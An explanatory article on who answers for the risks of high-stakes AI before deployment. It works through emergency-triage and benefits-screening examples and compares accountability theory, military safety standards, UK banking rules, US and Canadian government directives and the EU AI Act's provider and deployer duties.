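# Human oversight of high-stakes AI: who answers for the risk before a system goes live

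## What the principle requires and the terms used to discuss it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements by which people decide whether to use an AI system, watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Where an error could cause someone to lose their health, liberty or livelihood, some laws, government directives and company policies also require that, before the system runs, identifiable people judge the risk, decide whether to launch and settle how closely anyone will supervise the system afterwards. Those people must answer for their choices. Few people object to this in principle. The disagreements are over who should make these decisions, what answering for them involves, and whether a person monitoring the system can later make up for a careless decision to launch it.

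### Three decisions in an emergency department

One example is a hospital about to adopt software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which three emergency departments in one US health system adopted between 2021 and 2023. When a patient arrives, the software uses their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probability that they will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the triage nurse's screen within seconds, with a short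 written explanation, and the nurse may follow it or assign another level. Patients at the most urgent levels see a doctor first, those at the least urgent often go to a fast track, and those in the middle tend to wait longest.

The case is realistic. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* reports that nurses in nine pilot departments in Shanghai used a comparable system in 2025. The European Commission lists software that prioritises emergency patients as an example of a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. However, the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such uses by 16 months.

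The hospital has to decide whether to put the system into use and set the level of oversight, meaning how much people will review or monitor the system while it runs, or whether they can stop it. A nurse then has to decide what to do with each recommendation, which happens about 500 times a day across three departments of this size.

The launch decision and the oversight decision both come before the first patient, and together they determine most of what the nurse can do. Someone chooses the thresholds and decides whether the nurse must enter a level or the software files its own unless the nurse objects, whether disagreeing takes one click or a written reason, how many nurses are on shift, and who may switch the software off. In the US departments, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after adoption, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292.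 Levin and colleagues compared periods before and after adoption, so other changes may have affected those figures too, and the lead author works for Danaher, a diagnostics company. Still, if the software caused even part of the shift, it changed how the departments sorted thousands of patients, although each nurse still decided freely in each case and none of them chose the overall pattern.

Real-time supervision depends on earlier decisions, because an operator can step in before an output takes effect only if somebody has built that opportunity into the process and staffed it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) acknowledges that oversight can happen before deployment but treats real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene. That is a reasonable argument for emphasizing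 real-time supervision instead, and it is right for any single patient.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The usual terms for levels of oversight have long been used in the debate about weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined a "human-in-the-loop" weapon as one that could select targets and deliver force only on a human command (cited in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). American nuclear policy has since adopted the phrase. It bars executive agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

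The standard reference for civilian AI is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The panel published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human agency and oversight, which the panel said developers and users could achieve through three approaches.

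- Human-in-the-loop: a person must act or approve before each output takes effect. The triage nurse who has to enter a level for every patient is in the loop. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still explains the term this way: the software suggests, and a person validates or corrects before anything happens.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. If the software placed patients in the queue directly, and a senior nurse watched the queue and could move people up, that nurse would be on the loop.
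- Human-in-command: people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all, and can withdraw it. A medical director who refuses the product, confines it to daytime shifts or takes it out after a bad month is exercising command.

Command is the arrangement closest to the subject here, because those in command decide before deployment whether the risk is acceptable and what supervision the system will have. It is also the arrangement people mention least. "Human in the loop" has become the catch-all term. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, point out that people use the phrase both for supervising a model's development and for checking its answers in operation. They add that the phrase doesn't specify whether the human is someone who knows the subject, someone who knows the software, or someone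 with authority to overrule it.

The spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop is part of the trouble. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing it with the causal question of whether the process would produce an effective output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person's involvement is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, the involvement is corrective, which they compare to a switch. They keep the old labels, using "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement.

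An older scale of automation levels shows the benefit of the change. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind rather than degree, because silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6. An overworked nurse in a crowded emergency department will most likely not respond, so it matters a great deal which level the hospital chose.

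The distinction between a gate and a switch describes a person's position in the process, not how effective they are in it. A nurse who must click "approve" for every patient, and who clicks without looking, is still a gate, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risk. They read Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, as requiring that corrective capacity, and they conclude that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate. One person can occupy both positions, as a triage nurse often would, but then the person whose clicks keep the process moving is also supposed to view it from a critical distance. Where nobody else is available on the spot, Baum and Laux propose having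 an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation look at patterns across many cases.

Corrective involvement can also come before the individual decision. Besides people who watch in real time and people who review logs afterwards, the taxonomy has an "anticipatory" mode, in which someone sets the limits within which the system may act. Choosing the triage thresholds for a particular hospital would be an example, provided the people who set them can inspect the results and revise them. A hospital that fixes its thresholds once, with no way to revisit them, has made a design choice rather than exercised oversight. The decision to launch, which determines whether there will be a gate or a switch at all, is harder to place because Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation.

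### What it means to answer for a decision

The 2019 guidelines list accountability as a requirement separate from oversight. The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

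In the hospital, the actor might be the medical director who approved the launch. The forum might be the hospital's board, a health regulator, a court, a professional tribunal or an association of patients. Each would apply its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Consequences can be formal, like a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, like a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but they must be possible. That possibility separates accountability from the voluntary supply of information, so transparency alone is not enough. A company that publishes a long safety document has been open, but nobody has held it to account unless a particular body can question it and act on the answers.

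The principle is easy to confuse with three related ideas. Suppose the software recommends level 4 for a patient with unusual symptoms, the nurse agrees, and the patient collapses in the waiting area.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about. The threshold, the nurse's click, a full department and the software may all be causes, but software cannot owe anyone a justification. Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or compels to pay, and it may fall on the hospital as a corporate body without anyone first working out which employee did what. Blame is a moral judgement that somebody acted wrongly and lacks a good excuse. The medical director may have contributed little to this collapse, owe nothing in law and have decided sensibly on the evidence available, but would still have to explain the decision to launch. Bovens notes that forums often approve of what they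 hear and sometimes reward it.

Accountability in this sense is retrospective, but the risk decision has to be made before deployment. Bovens answers that people who expect to be questioned adjust their conduct in advance, and that a forum can sometimes demand the justification early, as when a parliamentary committee makes a minister defend a position before negotiating on it. How much the expectation of being questioned improves a decision to launch an AI system is an empirical question.

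### Many hands and the decision that nobody made

When the board or the regulator asks who decided the software was safe enough, it may get no clear answer. Engineers chose which outcomes to predict. Somebody set the thresholds, perhaps on the advice of a clinical group. A purchasing office compared prices, a committee approved the proposal without discussion, the IT department connected the software to the patient records, and the nurse entered a 4. Each can truthfully say that someone else took the decisive step. This is the problem of many hands, and it gets worse with time, because people leave before their choices take effect or turn out badly. Organisations then act on what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

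Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold to account. It can hold the organisation to account, so it doesn't have to identify individuals. It can hold the person at the top of the hierarchy to account for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which he thinks is hard to square with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their actual contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach but which requires somebody to reconstruct what each person did. Requiring a senior person to sign before launch combines the hierarchical and individual approaches. It settles in advance who will be questioned, and the signature records that person's own contribution, accepting the risk, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

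An AI system usually involves at least two organisations, which the AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, sets out both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A hospital that buys triage software is a deployer, and one that builds the software and runs it under its own name is also a provider. Usually, then, there are two launches, each with its own decision about risk. The software's provider knows more about the model, while the hospital knows more about its patients and night shifts.

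Several documents and judgements are supposed to make those decisions visible. An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm, how badly, and what will reduce the harm. An assessment of the triage software would have to consider, among others, patients whose vital signs do not show the danger they are in. The AI Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards, including the nurse's power to disagree, are in place. Risk acceptance is a formal decision by an authorised person that the residual risk is tolerable.

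A hypothetical error rate shows what the person who accepts the risk is accepting. The three US departments handled about 89,000 visits in the 180 days after adoption. If the software and the nurse together sent one patient in 10,000 to the fast track who should have seen a doctor at once, that would be about nine people in half a year. Those nine have to be weighed against the shorter waits for other patients and the number of patients the nurses would have misjudged without the software. A statistician can estimate these quantities, but statistics cannot settle whether nine is acceptable, and the law can leave unclear who decides. Article 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9* page, requires measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that does not specify who makes the judgment.

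There are five main views on how to fill that gap and what human review can add afterwards, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The first is that a named person with the authority to refuse must accept the residual risk before launch and answer for that decision. Others reply that an organisation should not approve its own risks, and that an outside body must give permission. A third view is that a person must make every consequential decision, whatever the software recommends and however good its record. Critics of human review call it a false safeguard, because the reviewer misses the system's errors and then takes the blame for them. Finally, some hold that where a system does better than people, people should leave individual decisions to it.

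## The view that a named person must accept the risk before launch

People who hold this view start from the premise that a machine cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. Software can print reasons for an output, but a regulator cannot discipline it. According to a line attributed to a 1979 IBM training presentation, a computer must never make a management decision because it can't be held accountable. The view described here is less strict and allows software to make even serious decisions, provided that an identifiable person has first accepted the risk of letting it do so.

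Holders of the view distrust committees because of the problem of many hands. A committee may still advise, but one person has to decide.

Requiring a named person to sign is supposed to change behaviour before anything goes wrong. An official who will have to defend the launch has reason to ask how many eligible people the software rejected in testing, who checked the figures, and what happens when the system fails. If the answers are poor, the official can refuse or approve a smaller launch. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* makes this case for US agencies. A reviewer who sees each output may lack the information, expertise, time or backing to challenge the system, so before deployment someone must have the power to suspend it, order further review and accept responsibility.

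The argument fails if the official cannot get the evidence, cannot refuse, or has nothing to fear from approving. Requiring a personal signature can also make officials too cautious, because they may face an inquiry over a harmful launch but seldom over a useful system that never launched. Delay also does harm when thousands of claimants are waiting for an answer.

### Precedents in safety engineering and banking

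Engineers worked this way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, dates from 2012, but the first version appeared in 1969. A programme team lists each hazard and rates its severity and probability. The most severe category, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The team then uses a table to combine the two ratings into a low, medium, serious or high risk. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if the team rates its probability as "occasional", a serious risk if "remote", and still a medium risk even if "improbable".

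The team reduces the risk as far as it can, checks that the reduction worked, and takes the remaining risk to someone with the authority to accept it. Under the department's acquisition rules, the programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks go to the head of acquisition for the whole service, such as the Army. A representative of the equipment's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. All of this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard. A separate Pentagon directive also requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons.

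The standard also ranks ways of reducing a hazard. Designing it out comes first, and procedures and training come last because they depend on people behaving as planned. The European Data Protection Supervisor took a similar position on automated decisions in a May 2026 checklist. Under that checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design, and the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risk. MIL-STD-882E also treats missing evidence about software as a danger. If a team skips some of the analysis and testing required for the most critical software, the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

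The UK introduced personal responsibility for senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, each senior manager at a UK bank has had a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager, but they have to show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

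In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready to run the platform, and it penalised him for that rather than for the faults in the software. Requiring a named person to sign for the risk is meant to make that person seek such assurance before launch, although a fine five years later is a slow deterrent.

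### How governments turn risk into a level of oversight

Under MIL-STD-882E, the level of risk determines who must sign off on it. Under public rules for AI, it also determines how closely people must supervise the system once it runs.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, in its second edition of January 2020, has the simplest method. An organisation rates the probability and severity of harm as high or low, which gives a matrix of four boxes. It then decides whether a person should be in the loop, over the loop (supervising and able to take over when something unexpected happens), or out of the loop. Product recommendations in an online shop rate low on both, so people can be out of the loop. The organisation should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could usefully take part, which may not be possible in high-speed trading.

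The framework is voluntary and does not set a level of oversight for each box. The difficult box is the one with low probability and high severity, where the triage software from the previous section would probably fall. Two organisations could put the same software there and choose different levels of oversight. In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and define the points at which a person must approve an action.

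Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose tying oversight more closely to risk. Low-risk systems get a human on the loop, and medium- or high-risk systems get one in the loop. They place human-in-command above both, for governance and the most sensitive uses. Yet their example of command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects each safety prediction in a clinical trial, which is a human in the loop. On the view considered here, command cannot be reserved for the top level, because somebody also has to decide that a low-risk system may run with little supervision.

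The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* dates to 3 April 2025, tells federal agencies to identify a single category of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists the memorandum's health care examples, which include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance. Triage software in a veterans' hospital would therefore count as high-impact.

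Before using such a system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data quality and likely effects. It must also include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person accepting the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not require a person to make each final decision.

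Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, so the deadline was 3 April 2026. An agency must safely stop using a system that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer waives one or more of the requirements. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* adds that the agency must publish any waiver and report it to the budget office.

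The waiver gives a great deal of power to one named official, who is also expected to promote AI. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet under which Chief AI Officers are "to serve as change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Requiring a signature is meant to give the signer a reason to ask hard questions. A duty to speed adoption weakens that reason, though an advocate for AI may still judge risks well.

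Canada's rules are the most detailed of the three. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It covers software that makes, or helps officials make, administrative decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that AI used for anything else falls outside the directive but is still subject to privacy and security rules.

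The process starts with a questionnaire, which a department answers at the beginning of the design phase. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as of 28 May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines many of the requirements. Before launch, the department answers the questions again to check that the answers describe the system it built, and publishes the result. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

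An assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, is responsible for all this unless the head of the department names someone else. The questionnaire asks for that official's name.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows software to make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. These rules appear in both the directive's 2023 text and a revision the government proposed in 2024.

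The 2023 directive required no specific approval at the lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed giving that decision to the assistant deputy minister. It also proposed that people be able to override the software at every level and that departments record each override. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the improvements.

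### Scoring a benefits-screening tool

Suppose a Canadian department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit. The software would approve straightforward claims and refuse those that seemed ineligible, and an official would review a decision only if the applicant complained. The Secretariat's guide lists the maximum score for each area of risk but not the points for each answer, so the scores in the right-hand column are invented.

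| Area of risk | Maximum points | Benefits-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 96 |

The tool's raw score is 96 out of 169, or 56.8%. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%, so the raw score puts the tool at Level III.

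The mitigation questions come next, covering consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of those points (61.6, so 62 in practice). The benefits tool's raw score of 96 places it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points instead of 61, the score falls to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, which is 48.3% of the maximum, and the tool drops to Level II.

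That single point determines whether the department could run the software as designed. At Level III it could not, because an official would have to make every final decision and the deputy head would have to approve the launch. At Level II the software could refuse disabled applicants by itself. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve the launch under the 2024 proposal, but the 2023 text requires no specific approval.

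A department might find the extra point by letting officials override the software. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses an older version of the questionnaire, records two points for allowing overrides and one for keeping a log of them. Those points can help to remove the requirement that an official make the decision.

Changing the answers about risk can move the tool back up. Suppose the department has its 62 mitigation points, and an outside reviewer disputes three answers. The department rated the effects on applicants' health and economic interests as moderate, and called a wrong refusal "likely reversible". The reviewer argues that someone without the benefit may lose their home or go without treatment, and that a later payment won't undo that harm. The department changes the first two answers to "very high" and the third to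 "irreversible". If each step on these four-step scales adds one point, the raw score rises by six.

| Case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation just short | 96 | 61 | 96 | 56.8% | III | An official | Deputy head |
| One more mitigation point | 96 | 62 | 81.6 | 48.3% | II | The software may | Assistant deputy minister (2024 proposal) |
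| Three risk answers changed | 102 | 62 | 86.7 | 51.3% | III | An official | Deputy head |

Like the benefits tool, any project with a raw score from 87 to 99 falls from Level III to Level II if it earns the deduction. A project that earns the deduction needs about 152 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV, so the Treasury Board will rarely have to approve a well-documented system, however much harm it could do.

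Adding up points also means that modest scores for data and project management can dilute the weight given to severe harm to the people affected. A system with the worst possible answer to every question in the impact area would score 52 points there. If it scored zero everywhere else, which no real project would, its total would be 30.8% of the maximum, placing it at Level II. MIL-STD-882E prevents this by rating any hazard that could kill someone as at least medium risk unless the team eliminates it.

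A department can be stricter than the level requires. In November 2025 Canada's immigration department published an assessment of software for extending study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw score of 58, a mitigation score of 69 and a result of Level II. The rules would have allowed the software to decide alone, but the department built it only to confirm that an applicant is eligible, and it can never refuse anyone. An officer checks security and criminal records and makes the final decision on every file.

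### The team that wants to launch fills in the form

Critics can point out that the people who complete the questionnaire usually want the system. The employment department's assessment illustrates this concern. The department had a backlog of employment insurance claims to recalculate, with about 300,000 new items arriving each year. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change a claimant's benefit, so that the programme could close the cases with no predicted change and officers could concentrate on the rest. A senior economic analyst in the benefits branch answered the questions, and the result was Level I.

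The model was right about unchanged benefits 90% of the time. The department said the worst outcome would be the model putting someone who was owed more money in the "no change" group, but the analyst rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". The analyst justified the ratings for duration, rights and dignity by pasting in the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload. The assessment also states that the system would interface with other IT systems, but includes a mitigation point for a closed system with no connection to any other.

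The Level I rating may still have been right. Staff planned random checks on the files in the "no change" group, and an officer would recalculate the benefit of anyone who asked about their file. But the form mostly recorded why the branch wanted the software, where it should have recorded why the branch thought it was safe.

Defenders of the directive reply that outsiders check the work. From Level II, a department must consult at least one qualified expert, or at least two at Level IV, and must publish the review or a plain summary before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows experts from government, universities, civil society and outside companies, as well as members of an advisory board specified by the Secretariat. An expert who read the employment department's form closely would probably have caught the contradiction.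 But a company under contract to the department has less reason to be blunt than a university researcher, and M-25-21 requires only a reviewer from elsewhere in the same agency.

The Canadian arrangement has a circularity that requiring more experts at higher levels wouldn't fix. Level I requires no peer review, so a team that wrongly rates its system at Level I also avoids the expert who might have pointed out the mistake.

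The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat adds to the problem by telling respondents who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, where the department gets less credit, but for questions about risk it means that ignorance can lower the impact level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) softens this a little by letting respondents answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data are biased or represent the people the programme serves, and by asking them to explain why. The military standard gives a team a much better reason to find out, because it counts missing tests of critical software as high risk.

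Defenders also reply that publication works at every level. Anyone can download the employment insurance assessment and find its weak answers, but a member of the public cannot make the department respond. The Government of Canada's 2024 proposal went further by requiring the assistant deputy minister, whatever the system's level, to approve a summary of how it was fair, effective and transparent, and to send that summary to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence, and a team that expects to be asked will take more care over its answers. A later section examines the evidence on whether departments complete these assessments and whether the assessments change any decisions.

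### A name without the power to refuse

The other objection is that the person who signs may have the formal right to refuse but little practical freedom to do so. Suppose the assistant deputy minister for disability benefits reads the assessment of the screening tool and doubts it. The minister has already announced shorter waiting times, another branch holds the contract with the supplier, and the programme has no money for further testing. If the assistant deputy minister signs and the launch goes badly, everyone else can blame the person who signed.

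Supporters of named responsibility mostly accept the point and conclude that the named person must have the power to act. Sending higher risks to more senior officials helps, because they can usually delay a programme, find the money to fix it or defend a refusal to a minister. FedScoop's list of what agencies need before deployment includes officials with explicit authority to override or suspend a system. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should document roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures, so that an official with doubts at least knows where to raise them.

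The power to suspend a system matters most after launch. Suspending it after a bad month is easier to defend than refusing to launch it, because the official can point to recorded errors and complaints. Refusing at the outset means stopping a project that colleagues have worked on for two years, possibly because of a worry. But an official can use the power to suspend only if the department has another way to do the work, and the power is of little use if the department has already let its claims officers go. The Government of Canada's 2025 questionnaire asks whether the department has a non-automated alternative in case the system is unavailable for a long time.

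British banking law protects the signer differently, by making a senior manager's liability depend on whether they took reasonable steps, given their position. A manager who asked for test results, recorded an objection and told the board that the budget was too small has a defence, even if the launch fails. This also gives the board a reason to listen, since the record will show that it was warned. Canada's directive has no equivalent test. Its 2023 text refers to possible consequences, under the government's general compliance framework, for institutions and individuals who do not comply. The 2024 proposal dropped that section.

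A drawback of moving the decision upwards is that more senior officials tend to know less about the system. An assistant deputy minister may have watched the benefits tool run, but a deputy head is responsible for an entire department and will probably rely on a summary written by people who want approval. At Level IV the decision passes to the Treasury Board, which is a committee, and supporters of a named decision-maker distrust committees. Its members are ministers who have to defend their decisions in Parliament, and Bovens allows that collective responsibility can work in a cabinet. Still, no individual minister has to explain why they thought the software was safe enough.

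## How European Union law divides the decision between maker and user

Canada's directive assigns the decision on riskier systems to more senior officials. The EU's AI Act instead divides the decision between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it, and gives both duties.

For example, a software company sells a recruitment tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A private logistics firm buys it to fill warehouse and office jobs. The firm's recruiters look at the ranking but are free to ignore it when they decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer. Most of the rules below will not apply to such tools until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

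### Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification

Before selling the tool, the provider has to work out whether it is high-risk under the Act. This depends on the tool's intended purpose, which the provider itself sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including employment, which covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

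Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, adding a human reviewer has no effect on whether a system falls under a listed use, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The provider therefore can't rely on the argument that the tool only advises and a recruiter makes every decision. One of the Commission's examples, almost identical to the tool here, ranks candidates for recruiters who can review and override the ranking. It is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decisions. Another example is software that checks applicants' backgrounds. Human review is formally part of the process, but an employer with many applicants may drop those flagged as "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

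Human involvement can matter in a narrower way, by helping to show that a listed system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). A provider can exempt a system that does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify, as could software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, the European Commission considers it high-risk because that choice affects who can get the job.

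The ranking tool cannot qualify for the exemption because it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work, and a suitability score does this. The provider also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting the tool into modules that look harmless separately, because the Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

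Providers of other tools decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. This creates the same circularity as Canada's Level I, because a wrongly exempted system escapes the Act's checks. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but it took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 July 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

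### What the provider decides before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse would include a recruiter ignoring an instruction to look beyond the first page of the ranking. The provider then has to reduce the risks in roughly the order that the American military standard uses, with information and training for the deployer last.

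The risk that remains must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider has to test the tool against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but it chooses them itself. If the tool gives low scores to 8% of qualified applicants with unbroken careers and 12% of those who have spent more than a year out of work, then among 10,000 qualified applicants with such a gap, 400 more get low scores than would at the 8% rate. Discrimination law might forbid the difference, for example because women take more career breaks, but Article 9 gives no figure for an acceptable difference. The provider has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, although the applicants bear it.

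The provider also makes the first decisions about human oversight. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Before the sale, the provider has to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It could hide each score until the recruiter has read the CV, or tell customers to read a sample of the applications that the tool ranked low. It also decides whether the software can send rejections automatically unless a recruiter objects, which would make the recruiter a switch rather than a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

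As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to do five things.

- They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A recruiter might need to know that the scores are less reliable for applicants with foreign qualifications.
- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
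- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might only mean that a CV resembles those of past employees, and a recruiter could easily read it as an 80% chance of doing the job well.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the recruitment tool, that would presumably mean that no rejections go out while it is off.

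The provider has to make these five things possible, which is harder for AI agents that take many steps before anyone checks their work. Article 14 doesn't require proof that anyone does them, so the tool may still comply if recruiters can override the ranking but never do.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although mistakes in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

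### The provider usually checks itself

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for matters such as testing, data and risk management. The system includes an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A provider could use this framework to record who may declare the residual risk acceptable. The provider could name one executive, but could also give the job to a committee or spread it across several departments.

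The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, with no outside body involved. The same applies to every other area in Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems may check themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the law on those products, and it is high-risk under the Act only if that law requires a third-party assessment.

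The provider of the recruitment tool then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The declaration must include the name and function of the person who signed it. That person confirms on the company's behalf that the tool meets the Act's requirements, which is narrower than accepting the residual risk and answering for that decision. The Act has no equivalent of the British rules for senior bankers.

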